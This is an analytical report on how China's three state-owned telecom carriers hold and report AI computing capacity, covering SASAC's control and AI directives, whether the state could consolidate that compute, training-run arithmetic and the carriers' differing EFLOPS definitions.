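# China's state telecom carriers and central enterprises as hosts of AI computing

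## The carriers, their state owner and the question of consolidation

The Chinese state controls China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, which carry most of the country's telephone and internet traffic. The three carriers also run some of China's largest data centers, where they operate growing numbers of AI accelerators, the specialised chips used to train and run AI models. Chinese officials call this capacity intelligent computing to distinguish it from ordinary servers. The carriers rent it to customers and use it to train their own models.

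Whether Beijing could quietly combine the carriers' computing for one very large AI project, outside private laboratories such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, depends on ownership, engineering and disclosure. Controlling the company that owns a data center does not by itself give the government a supercomputer, because the chips may belong to a customer, be in use already, or be spread across many cities.

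### From telephone exchanges to AI clusters

Telephone companies need rooms with dependable power, cooling and fiber-optic lines for their switching equipment. Around the turn of the century, Chinese websites began to need the same things, and the carriers entered the data center business by renting them space in their buildings. China Telecom and China Unicom had a head start because between them they had inherited the old fixed-line network. China Mobile began as a purely mobile operator and later moved into fixed lines and large-scale data centers.

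In colocation, the oldest form of the business, the carrier supplies the rack, the power and the network connection, and the customer brings its own machines. In cloud computing, the carrier also supplies the machines and rents them out by the hour or month. Renting out AI accelerators is cloud computing with much more expensive chips. The distinction between colocation and cloud computing affects any claim about who holds China's computing, because a colocation carrier owns the hall but not the customer's chips inside it.

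The carriers stay in the computing business because its revenue is growing. In the first half of 2026, China Mobile's communications revenue fell 5.7% to RMB350.4 billion, partly because of a change in value-added tax, while its computing revenue rose 14.0% to RMB52.9 billion (*Interim Report 2026*, 2026). China Unicom (2026) reported that its computing revenue grew 13% to RMB41.9 billion over the same period, while its total service revenue fell slightly. China Telecom's cloud revenue rose 7.8% to RMB61.8 billion (*Announcement of Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026*, 2026).

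The carriers define these lines differently, and none of them measures AI. China Mobile's includes consumer cloud storage. The company's intelligent computing services, probably the part closest to renting out accelerators, earned RMB5.3 billion, a tenth of the line and 130% more than a year earlier. Telephony and broadband still pay for most of what the carriers build. China Mobile (2026) reported operating revenue of RMB1,050 billion for 2025, more than the other two together. The figure in China Telecom's *Announcement of Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* was RMB529.6 billion, and China Unicom (2026) reported RMB392.2 billion.

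### Who owns a carrier, and who runs it

A central enterprise is a state-owned company that China's central government supervises directly; provinces and cities supervise their own state-owned companies. The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission of the State Council (SASAC) supervises the carriers and acts as the state's shareholder in most central enterprises. Each carrier has an unlisted state parent, which answers to SASAC, and a listed subsidiary with outside shareholders. SASAC does not directly hold shares in the listed subsidiaries.

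China Mobile's parent, China Mobile Communications Group (CMCC), sits under SASAC. CMCC holds nearly all of its shares in China Mobile Limited, which is listed in Hong Kong and Shanghai, through a Hong Kong holding company and, below that, one in the British Virgin Islands. The listed company owns operating subsidiaries in all 31 provincial-level regions of the mainland. China Mobile reported that CMCC's direct and indirect stake was about 68.67% at the end of June 2026, with public investors holding the rest. That stake lets CMCC pass any ordinary resolution alone. A special resolution under Hong Kong law, such as one to change the company's articles, requires three quarters of the votes cast, so CMCC may need support from other shareholders.

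China Mobile's *2025 年年度报告* (2026), the annual report for its Shanghai listing, lists its parent, CMCC, as the "actual controller" and lists no controller above it. SASAC has authority over CMCC because CMCC is a central enterprise.

State control is easier to see in appointments than in share registers. The Communist Party's personnel department and SASAC choose the heads of central enterprises and move people between companies much as a ministry moves its officials. China Mobile's *Annual Report 2025* shows that its chairman, Chen Zhongyue, has held senior posts at three nominal competitors. He was a vice president of China Telecom's parent and then chairman of China Unicom, before becoming chairman of China Mobile's unlisted parent in October 2025 and of the listed company in December. His finance chief came from State Grid, the state electricity network, and one of his vice presidents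 used to run the radio bureau of the industry ministry, which regulates the carriers.

China Mobile, the listed company, states in its report that its controlling shareholder acts through the shareholders' meeting and has not interfered, directly or indirectly, in the company's decisions. This may well be accurate as a description of procedure, and four of the seven directors in that report were independent. But all seven of the executive directors and vice presidents then in office also held posts at the parent, so the parent would hardly need to interfere.

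Private laboratories differ on each of these points. DeepSeek's founder controls DeepSeek, Moonshot has founders and venture investors, and the Qwen and Seed teams work inside Alibaba and ByteDance. The government can regulate, subsidise or pressure these firms, and they probably could not refuse it much, but no state shareholder chooses their leaders.

Purpose also differs, though less clearly. SASAC has ordered central enterprises to pursue AI, and it grades their work. China Telecom reported that SASAC had given a Grade A to the cloud research base and the innovation consortium that the company leads. The chairman's statement in the same results begins with the company's "responsibilities in building China's strength in cyberspace" before turning to revenue. It also announces a dividend of 75% of half-year profit. A company with that payout cannot treat its data centers purely as a national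 asset, even if most of the dividend goes to a state parent.

The carriers have a common owner but remain separate companies that compete for customers. Where they share property, they do so through separate firms that charge for it. Their parent companies all own stakes in China Communications Services (ChinaCCS), which builds and maintains networks. ChinaCCS's *Shareholding Structure* lists these stakes as 48.99% for China Telecom's parent, 8.78% for China Mobile's and 3.41% for China Unicom's, as of June 2025.

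China Tower is the more instructive case. The carriers founded this joint company in 2014 at the government's direction and sold it their mobile masts the following year. China Mobile now owns 28% of it and reported about RMB25.7 billion of expenses with it in 2025, mostly for leasing, maintaining and powering masts. So the state has pooled the carriers' infrastructure before, when it judged that three sets of masts were wasteful. It did so openly, over more than a year, and the carriers then leased back the masts they had sold.

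### What consolidation would mean

Analysts who look for signs of a Chinese crash program in advanced AI, a state-run push like the Manhattan Project, watch for computing to move under state control. They reason that because China's best-known models come from private laboratories, a government that wanted its own project would have to requisition chips from companies or buy them in bulk, and that either step would probably leave traces.

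The carriers make this indicator somewhat less useful, because state-controlled companies already hold a good deal of computing. China Mobile counts 112,700 PFLOPS of built and rented capacity, and China Telecom counts more than 118.8 EFLOPS that it owns or can access (the units are explained below). Ownership of the part that belongs to the carriers would not have to be transferred.

Consolidation, in the sense that might cause alarm, means bringing AI computing, and the right to decide its use, under one authority for a common purpose. Holding many data centers falls far short of that. The definition is easier to apply as four tests, because a given set of chips can pass some and fail others.

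One test is whether a state company owns the accelerators, or instead owns the building, leases the chips, or merely has a software link to a partner's cluster. Leased chips go back to their owner when the lease ends, and a partner can disconnect its cluster.

Another is the power to reassign chips that are already in use, and how fast that can be done. Inside each carrier this power seems to be moving towards the center. China Mobile has set up an Office of Computing Power whose tasks include "centralized scheduling" of its computing. China Unicom describes a group-wide reform under the principle of "One China Unicom". Reforms like these suggest that authority used to lie further down, perhaps with the provincial companies, which are large enough to have held much of it. China Mobile's Guangdong subsidiary alone had revenue of RMB117.7 billion in 2025. An office inside China Mobile has no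 authority over China Telecom's machines. An order covering both carriers would have to come from SASAC or above, and it would have to contend with the carriers' existing contracts with customers.

Whether a fleet is concentrated depends on how its accelerators are connected. A large training run needs thousands of accelerators working in lockstep, normally on one fast local network. A fleet's national total does not show whether it includes any such clusters, or how many.

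The last factor is secrecy, the ability to do all this unnoticed. The listed companies are poorly suited to it because they must publish their dealings with their own parents. For example, China Mobile disclosed that leasing of machine rooms and transmission ducts between it and its parent, CMCC, came to RMB10.9 billion in 2025, under a cap of RMB15.2 billion that its board had approved in January. A very large sale of computing to the parent would presumably appear in the same disclosures. A project on the unlisted parent's books might not, because the parent has no public investors to inform.

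Suppose a carrier owns a ten-thousand-card cluster, meaning about 10,000 accelerators on one fast network, and has leased all of it to a private laboratory for three years. The cluster passes the tests of ownership and concentration. It fails the test of reassignment unless the carrier breaks the contract, and the laboratory would then be unlikely to keep the loss of the chips secret.

### The arithmetic of a training run

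Judging concentration requires knowing how much computing a training run takes. This work is counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOPS, with a capital S, measures a machine's speed in operations per second. One PFLOPS is 10^15 operations per second and one EFLOPS is 10^18, so China Mobile's 112,700 PFLOPS and 112.7 EFLOPS are the same quantity. Carriers usually quote peak speed at FP16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits.

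A widely used approximation gives the work:

training work (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text on which it trains. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about 2, one multiplication and one addition, and working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change takes about 4 more. Many current models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network. For these, the formula uses only the active parameters, meaning those a token uses, and the total number can be many times larger. The approximation leaves out some of the arithmetic for long texts, as well as the failed runs and experiments that come before a final run.

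Time follows from the work:

training time (seconds) ≈ training work ÷ (chips × peak speed per chip × MFU)

Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes to useful model arithmetic during the run. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another.

Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 400 trillion operations per second, has a combined peak of 4 EFLOPS. At an MFU of 40%, it delivers 1.6 × 10^18 useful operations per second and finishes the run in 3.75 million seconds, or about 43 days. At an MFU of 20%, the run takes 87 days, the same as with half as many chips at 40%.

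If China Mobile's 112.7 EFLOPS replaces the cluster's 4 EFLOPS in the formula, still at 40%, the run takes about a day and a half. That estimate holds only if all of those chips are free and connected by a network fast enough for them to work as one machine, so a fleet total by itself is poor evidence of what a carrier could train.

Occupancy, the share of installed capacity in use or sold, shows whether chips are free. Carriers call it utilization, which can be confused with model FLOPs utilization (MFU). China Mobile reports utilization above 90% for its in-service resources, and this figure should be read as occupancy. Chips that a customer rents but leaves idle still count as occupied, even though they are training nothing. For a government looking for capacity, the 90% is mostly bad news because it implies that a large new project would have to displace existing users.

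Much of the demand is for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. Inference takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, since there is no backward pass, so the hypothetical model above would need about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. Each request needs only a small group of chips and is independent of the others, so a carrier can spread the work over many modest sites, and a slow link between two cities does little harm. In training, the chips must repeatedly combine their results before any of them can continue, so one slow link can hold up thousands of chips.

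Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model improves by making many attempts at a task, makes the distinction between training and serving a little less clear, because generating the attempts resembles serving. The carriers now promote ordinary serving more than any other business. China Telecom sells nationwide packages of tokens to its customers, much as it sells mobile data, and China Mobile has opened a Token Office. Accelerators that a carrier installs for serving count in full towards its EFLOPS, even if they would suit a large training run poorly.

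## How SASAC directs central enterprises towards AI

SASAC held its first meeting with central enterprises devoted to AI in February 2024, and has since repeated and expanded its instructions. It wants the companies to build intelligent computing centers, develop models, assemble data and use AI in their own industries. The carriers already sell some of these services.

Most of SASAC's instructions on AI reached the public as speeches or press summaries of meetings. They show managers what their owner wants, but little in them is enforceable. Formal documents, with reference numbers and dates, come more often from the carriers' regulator, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), and even those tend to invite or encourage action rather than require it. The SASAC statements described below set no minimum amount of computing for carriers to install, no deadline and no penalty.

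### From the first meeting to the 2026–30 plan

Zhang Yuzhuo, SASAC's chairman at the time, addressed the first meeting on 19 February 2024. *SOEs' AI push may transform industries* (Zhong, 2024) reports that SASAC told central enterprises to include AI in their overall plans, build intelligent computing centers faster and assemble datasets that combine text, images and other material. It also asked them to make better use of research platforms that several central enterprises share. The phrase "concentrating resources in the most needed and advantageous areas", from the same meeting, probably means that each company should choose carefully where to spend, rather than that companies should consolidate their resources, since SASAC did not propose that any one body should hold them.

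At the meeting, ten state firms signed a pledge to open "application scenarios" to outside developers, according to China Policy, a consultancy. An application scenario is a particular job inside a company that AI might do, such as checking coal quality, and opening one means letting those developers work on it. The term recurs in most of the later orders.

China Telecom responded within days. Global Times' *SOEs ramp up AI deployment as government calls for industry upgrades* (2024) carried a statement from the company on 28 February. On 1 March its cloud arm, 天翼云 (2024), cited the meeting and presented its own products as the response, including Xirang, a platform that distributes computing work across different locations. Such a platform could not have been built in the eleven days since the meeting, so China Telecom was presenting existing work as a response to the new order. This is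 a reason not to treat every carrier project as the result of an instruction.

SASAC calls its campaign the "AI+" special action. Central enterprises' investment in the AI industry grew 46% in 2024, according to the news site 环球网, though that figure covers far more companies than the carriers. In August 2025 SASAC published a first list of 40 valuable application scenarios. Economic Daily's *From “Bonsai-Style” Pilots to “Rainforest-Scale” Applications* (2025) took its title from the stated aim of moving from small showpieces to wide use.

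The same month, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a nationwide "AI+" guideline that did set numerical targets. New kinds of smart devices and AI agents are to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030 (Ren, 2026, *Central SOEs urged to ramp up digital efforts*). These targets apply to the whole economy and measure how widely people use AI, so a carrier could help meet them without owning a large training cluster.

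SASAC's language on computing grew stronger in early 2026. On 28 January its vice-chairman, Pang Xiaogang, announced a dedicated AI strategy for 2026–30, the period of the 15th Five-Year Plan. *Central SOEs key engines of 'AI Plus' industrial push* (Zhong, 2026) lists what the strategy would speed up, including clusters of Chinese-made accelerators and a national computing network. The network would link data centers in different regions so that customers could use distant capacity. Pang said central enterprises had already developed more than 1,000 application scenarios, and he singled out energy and robots for the next phase.

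At a deployment meeting on 10 February, Zhang said that central enterprises should be key providers of intelligent computing infrastructure. This gave them a national role, whereas the instructions at the 2024 meeting were mostly to build. *AI sector urged to better serve overall development* (Ren, 2026) summarises the other requests. SASAC wanted breakthroughs in large language models, faster development of research samples into industrial products, better data governance, and applications close to each company's main business. It also called for more "effective investment" in computing, which the companies should plan together with electricity supply. Chinese officials use the word "effective" to warn against building for the sake of building.

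Vice-chairman Li Zhen's statements in May 2026 were mostly about smart factories and digital technology. The computing in Ren's May report came from China Mobile, which had just brought a hub in Chengdu into full operation. State firms can store and exchange data there and train models on 1,675 PFLOPS of intelligent computing, about 1.5% of the total China Mobile claims.

By July SASAC had a new head, Cheng Fubo, but its line on AI did not change. SASAC released more scenarios and datasets at the World AI Conference and promised to speed up computing infrastructure, according to 证券时报's *国务院国资委：将深入推进央企“AI+”专项行动 加快算力基础设施建设*. At a meeting at the end of the month, its Party committee told enterprises to deepen "AI+" and develop new industries in ways that suited each company, but said more about hitting the year's targets and cutting costs, according to 第一财经's *国务院国资委：深化央企“人工智能+”专项行动，因企制宜培育新兴产业和未来产业*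 (2026).

Dai Xi, who runs SASAC's planning bureau, gave the fullest account of results on 28 September 2026. He reported 100 benchmark scenarios across 20 industries and more than 100 industry models built on China Telecom's Xingchen and China Mobile's Jiutian (陈, 2026, *央企“AI+”专项行动落地百个标杆场景*). For 2026–30, he named industry as the main field of application and promised that investment in computing networks would keep growing, but he gave no figure.

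At another Party committee meeting, SASAC moved closer to central planning by calling for overall coordination of where computing infrastructure is built. In *《駐京專電》國務院國資委：持續優化國有經濟布局，加強關鍵核心技術攻關*, 黃 connected this to "East Data, West Computing", the national program that places data centers in western regions with plentiful energy. The committee also asked for more careful appraisal of projects. Coordinating sites could prevent duplicate data centers, but it does not let SASAC decide which jobs run on the chips.

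SASAC may have issued stricter instructions that are not public. CECEP (2025), a central enterprise in environmental services, described a meeting where companies were urged to carry out SASAC's "AI+ action plan" rigorously. If that plan is a written document, it could set company-level targets that do not appear in the speeches.

### Why managers obey vague orders

Each year SASAC assesses the people who run central enterprises. The *China Securities Journal* (March 2026) reported that it uses different criteria for different industries and companies, an approach it calls "one enterprise, one policy". At a seminar for company heads in July 2026, SASAC announced the previous year's results for business performance, boards of directors and Party-building. *Securities Times* (证券时报) also reported an instruction to enforce executives' fixed terms and performance contracts strictly. A chairman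 therefore has good reason to show progress on "AI+" even without a numerical target. How much AI counts towards a carrier's grade is not public, and profit certainly counts too.

Research gets more lenient treatment than other spending. Under assessment rules that SASAC issued in 2019, it can add a company's research spending back to profit, so that funding research does not make a chairman look like a poor manager. In October 2026 the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council went further by encouraging state firms to set up research reserves. According to 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】中辦、國辦：全面實施「人工智能+」行動，推動人工智能全方位賦能千行百業* (2026), a company would keep separate accounts for the reserve, and its owner would exempt the money from the usual test of whether state assets have kept their value. That could make an expensive training run easier to defend if the resulting model earned nothing.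 But this too is encouragement rather than a requirement, and the reserves are for research in general, not AI specifically.

Investment approval gives SASAC limited control over the carriers. Its 2017 investment rules leave most projects within a company's main business to the company and put projects outside it under closer review. Most data centers are probably close enough to a carrier's main business to need no special permission. SASAC has more influence over the broad direction of capital. It wants central enterprises to concentrate their assets in 20 of the economy's 97 industry categories, according to the *China Securities Journal*, and to earn at least 88% of their revenue there. It also has a monitoring system that tracks the companies' operations and flows of money in real time, supposedly without interfering in daily business. SASAC might notice through this system that a carrier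 was buying far more chips than usual, but it could not use the system to move a training job from one data center to another.

Some of the state capital for computing may come from elsewhere in the government. In June 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency, was one of several agencies drafting a plan for a national network of computing hubs, according to Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that most of the money would come from government debt and state investment funds, and that the plan was still at an early stage. Reuters' *China prepares US$295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* mentions earlier guidance under which new data centers that receive any state funds may use only Chinese AI chips.

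SASAC's strongest influence over central enterprises comes from appointing their leaders, a power it shares with the Communist Party. According to a translator's note in the English edition of MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), the State Council or the Party's Central Committee appoints these leaders, either directly or through another body such as SASAC or the Central Organization Department, the Party's personnel office. The Party has more say than SASAC at the three carriers, which belong to a group of about fifty central enterprises whose top leaders rank with vice-ministers. The Central Committee chooses the chairmen of these companies, and an official from the Organization Department normally announces the choice to the company's managers. SASAC's authority is mostly over the deputies.

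SASAC can give a carrier's chairman a poor grade, but it cannot replace him on its own authority. It would struggle to force three chairmen of vice-ministerial rank to hand over their machines for consolidation. The Party's leaders would find this much easier, because all three chairmen owe them their posts, and they could make their wishes known without a new law or a public SASAC order.

### Consortia that pool effort, and a few chips

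Besides giving orders, SASAC sponsors bodies in which companies work together. In February 2026 central enterprises formed a consortium for embodied intelligence, or AI that controls robots and other machines. Its members also include private companies, universities and research institutes, according to Xinhua's *China's central SOEs launch embodied intelligence consortium* (2026). They are to work on valuable applications, datasets, core technologies, industry coordination and the industry's links with finance. Xinhua mentioned no transfer of chips, data centers or staff, and no common budget. By contrast, the carriers transferred ownership of their masts to China Tower, their joint company.

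The data consortia also own little themselves. In April 2025, 13 central enterprises signed a pledge to build datasets on green and low-carbon industry. Officials from SASAC's planning bureau attended the signing. CECEP, which led the effort, listed "data accessibility without exposure" as one of its principles, meaning that a partner can use the data, for instance to train a model, without receiving a copy. By September 2026, Dai counted four such consortia, for energy, transport, low-carbon industry and finance, with more than a thousand datasets between them.

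The Huanxin Community, an open-source platform that SASAC launched in July 2025, offers the public free use of 2,200 Chinese-made accelerators. Huawei, the chip designer Moore Threads and the robot maker Unitree have joined the platform, which is separate from the robotics consortium. Between February and September 2026, its library grew from about 4,700 models to more than 30,000. But 2,200 accelerators are only about a fifth of a ten-thousand-card cluster, and SASAC is offering them to outside developers, which would be an unlikely first step for a government gathering chips for its own project.

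SASAC keeps founding such bodies, and in July 2026 it reported that work had begun on a fourth batch of nine innovation consortia across various fields. It also holds large meetings on technologies other than AI. In August it brought together 31 central enterprises to discuss 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. 联合早报's *国资委召开央企6G未来产业推进会* described requests about core technology, innovation platforms and applications, much like those SASAC makes about AI. SASAC promotes any technology it considers important this way, so the AI meetings look less like a mobilisation.

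### The industry ministry's computing campaign

MIIT also writes to central enterprises directly. In 2024, for example, it asked them for good examples of AI in industry (工业和信息化部, 2024). Its most relevant document, the *Notice of the Office of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology* (2025), launched a campaign to improve computing infrastructure. The notice is dated 18 February 2025 and addressed to provincial authorities and "relevant central enterprises". Unlike SASAC's speeches, it includes deadlines, technical targets and a procedure.

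MIIT published 22 tasks and invited companies and research bodies to apply. Each applicant could seek up to three projects and had to apply by 15 March. Central enterprises and provincial authorities then had until 31 March to confirm their recommendations, up to 20 projects each. A central enterprise could therefore screen and recommend applications from its own subsidiaries. MIIT would choose the participants, give them up to two years to finish, and then commission outside evaluators to compare the results. It planned to name up to three winners for each task and support them with unspecified "resources".

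Participation was voluntary. Applicants had to sign a letter committing to their task, but the procedure includes no penalty for missing a target. MIIT wanted results "by 2026", yet a two-year project chosen after March 2025 could run into 2027.

A few of the tasks relate closely to very large training runs. One is to develop a platform that can train models with trillions of parameters on ten-thousand-card clusters. The clusters would have to run stably for at least 30 days and spend at least 95% of that time on effective training. The 95% requirement measures interruptions, so a cluster could meet it and still have a low MFU. At least ten industrial users would then have to adopt the platform.

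MIIT also wanted software that could manage at least five computing centers as one system, even if they used different chips. A related task calls for AI computing centers in more than five of the country's designated computing hubs, with a system to sense demand and move work between regions. Software of this kind would be necessary for a government that wanted to direct the carriers' machines from one place, or for a cloud company that wanted to sell spare capacity in Gansu to a customer in Shanghai. The requirement for pilots in at least two industries suggests that MIIT had ordinary customers in mind.

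The rest of the list includes data storage, liquid cooling, carbon accounting and robots that inspect server rooms. MIIT was trying to improve the data center industry in general, and training at the largest scale was one part of that.

The *Implementation Opinions* are also a formal document, which MIIT, SASAC and six other government bodies drew up in December 2025. They set national targets for manufacturing by 2027, including 1,000 industrial AI agents, 100 datasets, 500 typical applications and deep use of three to five general-purpose models. They don't assign any of these targets to a particular company. They "encourage" central enterprises to experiment and to offer large-scale application scenarios, and promise to support telecom operators in providing AI services to industry.

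### Wide use, frontier models or one command

Nearly all of these documents focus mainly on industrial use. SASAC's officials count scenarios, datasets and industry models when they report success, and Dai named industry as the priority up to 2030. The officials also want better large language models as a base for building models for trains or steelworks, but they have not publicly told central enterprises to match the best systems of the private laboratories. The documents often propose coordinating where to build computing sites, how to connect them and how to find spare capacity, but none of the proposals would make one body responsible for all the chips.

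This emphasis spreads computing out, because some central enterprises build their own facilities when SASAC tells them all to apply AI to their main business. Economic Daily reported that China Railway Construction runs its tunnelling AI on Chinese hardware in its own AI computing center. More recent MIIT guidelines for telecom networks also encourage dispersed computing. Global Times' *China's top industry regulator issues guidelines to chart AI and digital infrastructure* reports a 2028 target of more than 75% coverage by city networks that can reach computing within one millisecond. Such quick access helps driverless cars and hospitals but does very little for training a model over months.

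SASAC asks for more computing without fixing its purpose, so a carrier could still later concentrate computing in several very large clusters while following instructions, and an outside observer would see nothing unusual. MIIT's campaign supports some of the software that a central operator would need. Bloomberg's sources expected China Mobile, China Telecom and other state firms to run most of the planned national network and to connect its hubs by 2028. If they do, the physical links between hubs will exist, whatever their original purpose.

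SASAC also merges central enterprises and reorganises their subsidiaries. In early 2024 one of its officials named information and communications among the fields due that year for "specialized integration", which means regrouping similar businesses under one company. *三大主线齐发力 央企年中会勾勒向新而行施工图* (刘, 2026) reported that restructuring was again a priority in the summer of 2026. Analysts at Changjiang Securities, a brokerage, expected future mergers to cut overcapacity and strengthen emerging industries. AI computing could be a candidate on either ground. None of these reports mentions a plan to merge the carriers' computing businesses.

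The evidence so far favors dispersal over concentration, because it includes both what SASAC and MIIT have asked for and what the companies then did. The case for concentration relies mainly on what the same orders would permit. Public documents reveal little about secret intentions, and the Party could privately give the carriers' chairmen a very different order. Carrying it out would still mean displacing the carriers' existing users, and "AI+" is adding more of them.

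## What the carriers' computing figures count

Each carrier publishes a single total for its intelligent computing and decides for itself which chips to count. China Telecom has the largest total, more than 118.8 EFLOPS, but about 40% of it belongs to partners. China Mobile's total includes chips it rents. China Unicom gives a total without defining it.

The table compares the three carriers as of mid-2026. China Unicom's figures come from its *2026 Interim Results Announcement* (2026), and the others come from China Mobile's and China Telecom's half-year results. The carriers have since published third-quarter results. The Standard's *China Mobile profit down 7.9pc for first three quarters* and *China Unicom's profit drops 33.6pc for first three quarters* (2026) update revenue and customer numbers but give no newer computing fleet totals.

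| | China Mobile | China Telecom | China Unicom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline total | 112.7 EFLOPS | over 118.8 EFLOPS | over 45 EFLOPS |
| Chips in the total | self-built and rented | self-owned and accessed | no definition |
| Carrier's own chips | no current figure (33.3 EFLOPS in mid-2025) | 70.8 EFLOPS | no figure |
| Number format | FP16 | no format given | no format given |
| Total at end of 2025 | 92.5 EFLOPS | 91 EFLOPS | 45 EFLOPS |
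| Occupancy claim | over 90% of in-service resources | 94% of intelligent computing | over 74%, apparently of cabinets |
| Data center power | about 3.75 GW (end of 2025) | nearly 8 GW | about 2.9 GW |

The power figures for China Mobile and China Unicom are the number of standard cabinets multiplied by 2.5 kW, the power both companies assign to each cabinet. None of the EFLOPS figures is audited. They appear in the chairmen's statements, and the auditors' reviews cover only the financial information.

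### Three definitions

China Telecom's definition is the most informative because it separates the company's own computing capacity from its partners'. The company owns 70.8 EFLOPS and can use about 48 more that belong to partners through Xirang, its scheduling platform. At the end of 2025 it owned 46 EFLOPS out of a total of 91, and partners owned about 45. Nearly all of the growth in the first half of 2026 therefore came from the 24.8 EFLOPS of chips that China Telecom added to its own fleet.

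China Mobile's total of self-built and rented chips covers sites of very different sizes. The Star's *China Mobile unveils massive AI infrastructure push* (2026) reports that a company presentation in July listed 12 regional AI computing centers, several very large clusters and 1,500 edge nodes, which are small sites close to customers. The presentation gave a total of "over 107 EFLOPS", about 5% below the 112.7 EFLOPS that China Mobile later reported for the end of June. The speaker may have used an older count or a slightly different scope, but in either case the totals are less accurate than their decimal places suggest.

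China Unicom's reported total barely changed in the first half of 2026. It was 45 EFLOPS at the end of 2025 and "exceeded 45" six months later, although the company added about 50,000 standard cabinets and spent much more on computing than a year earlier. Some of the new machines may not have been running yet, or "exceeded 45" may include a few EFLOPS of growth. Because the total is undefined, it may also include leased chips, in which case expiring leases could have offset chips that China Unicom added itself.

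The three totals add up to 276.5 EFLOPS, but that sum is not the carriers' combined capacity, because the same chips can be counted in more than one total. Suppose a private company in Inner Mongolia owns 4,000 accelerators and leases them to China Mobile, which counts them as rented. If the site is also connected to Xirang, China Telecom can count the same chips as accessed. They would then appear in two totals even though no central enterprise owns them. One carrier could also rent from another, with both counting the chips. The carriers' results do not list the partners' sites or the rented ones, so outsiders cannot measure the overlap.

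Number formats are another obstacle, because a chip performs more operations per second on shorter numbers. Nvidia's H100, for example, has a peak of 989 TFLOPS at 16 bits and twice that at 8 bits (one TFLOPS is 10^12 operations per second, a thousandth of a PFLOPS). China Mobile specifies FP16, and the other two carriers probably use it too, because it is the usual convention. But a total that counted some chips at their 8-bit speed would be larger without any more hardware.

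### China Mobile's rise from 33.3 to 92.5 EFLOPS

TelecomLead's *China Mobile H1 2025 results* (2025) gave China Mobile's computing capacity as 33.3 EFLOPS in the middle of 2025, and the same outlet's *China Mobile Reports Stable Revenue Growth in 2025* gave the total as 92.5 EFLOPS at the end of the year. Both figures are correct, but they count different things, so they don't show that the company's AI fleet almost tripled in the second half of the year.

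The 33.3 EFLOPS in China Mobile's *2025 Interim Results* (2025) is "self-built" capacity. A few pages later the same document gives a total of 61.3 EFLOPS, with a footnote explaining that this includes rented chips. The 92.5 in China Mobile's *2025 Annual Results* has a matching footnote, so the figure to compare it with is 61.3. The apparent rise then splits into two parts:

apparent rise: 92.5 − 33.3 = 59.2 EFLOPS

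rented chips that the first figure left out: 61.3 − 33.3 = 28.0 EFLOPS

growth on the same definition: 92.5 − 61.3 = 31.2 EFLOPS

The change of definition accounts for 47% of the apparent rise. The fleet grew by 51% in those six months, compared with the 178% that the mismatched figures imply. Growth then slowed to 22% in the first half of 2026.

The 31.2 EFLOPS of real growth may be owned chips, rented chips or both, because China Mobile's later statements give only the combined total. The rough limits on what it owns are 33.3 EFLOPS, if it rented everything it has added since mid-2025, and 84.7, if it built everything. Both limits assume that neither category has shrunk. China Telecom's 70.8 falls inside that range, so it is not clear which carrier owns more AI computing, a question that matters more for consolidation than which has the larger headline total.

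China Mobile's rack count changed in a similar way. The company reported more than 660,000 racks for outside customers in mid-2025 and more than 1.5 million "standard racks" at the end of the year. It is unlikely to have installed 840,000 racks in six months. A footnote to the later figure defines a standard rack as 2.5 kW of power, so a single cabinet that draws 100 kW counts as 40. If the data halls hardly changed between the two dates, the average physical rack had about 5.7 kW, which is plausible.

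SASAC grades the carriers' managers and wants more computing from them, which gives them a reason to put the broadest available figure in the headline. China Mobile explains its definitions in footnotes, so there is no need to suspect deception.

### From EFLOPS to chips

China Telecom's 70.8 EFLOPS is the best of these figures to convert into a number of chips because it leaves out partners' machines. The conversion divides the fleet's peak speed by the peak speed of one chip. Huawei's Ascend 910B is a natural choice, as China Telecom trains its models on Ascend chips. The 910B's FP16 peak is commonly quoted as about 320 TFLOPS, though versions of the chip differ.

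70.8 × 10^18 ÷ 320 × 10^12 ≈ 221,000 chips

Dividing by the H100's 989 TFLOPS instead gives about 72,000 chips. The 24.8 EFLOPS that China Telecom added in the first half of 2026 would take about 77,500 Ascend 910Bs or 25,000 H100s.

These numbers are useful for judging scale, but they are not an inventory. China Telecom does not give a chip count, and the number of chips needed to reach its stated capacity depends heavily on which chip is used. Huawei's later 910C, which puts two processors in one package, has a peak of nearly 800 TFLOPS, so only about 91,000 would be needed if China Telecom used nothing else. Xirang supports more than 20 types of chip, but that count includes partners' machines and does not show how many of each type China Telecom owns.

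The mix matters for training because different kinds of chips are hard to use together on one job. They differ in speed, in the software they need and in how they exchange results, and the fastest chips may have to wait for the slowest. For a very large run, 221,000 identical accelerators would be much more useful than a mix of many designs with the same total peak speed.

The conversion does not account for memory. Nvidia's H20, designed to comply with American export rules, has an FP16 peak of 148 TFLOPS, only about 15% of the H100's, but it has more memory than the standard H100 and reads it faster. When a model answers requests, the chip often spends more time fetching the model's parameters than doing arithmetic, so an H20 can be far more useful for that work than its share of a carrier's EFLOPS total suggests. For training, that share would be a fairly accurate measure of the chip's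 value.

Older chips count at full speed for as long as they stay on the books. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, has a peak of 312 TFLOPS, so it adds almost as much to a total as a 910B. Some of the carriers' chips may be several years old, out of warranty and slow to exchange data with other chips. China Telecom's 46 EFLOPS at the end of 2025 plus the 24.8 it added in the following half-year exactly equal its new total of 70.8, so either it retired almost nothing in that period or the 24.8 is already net of retirements.

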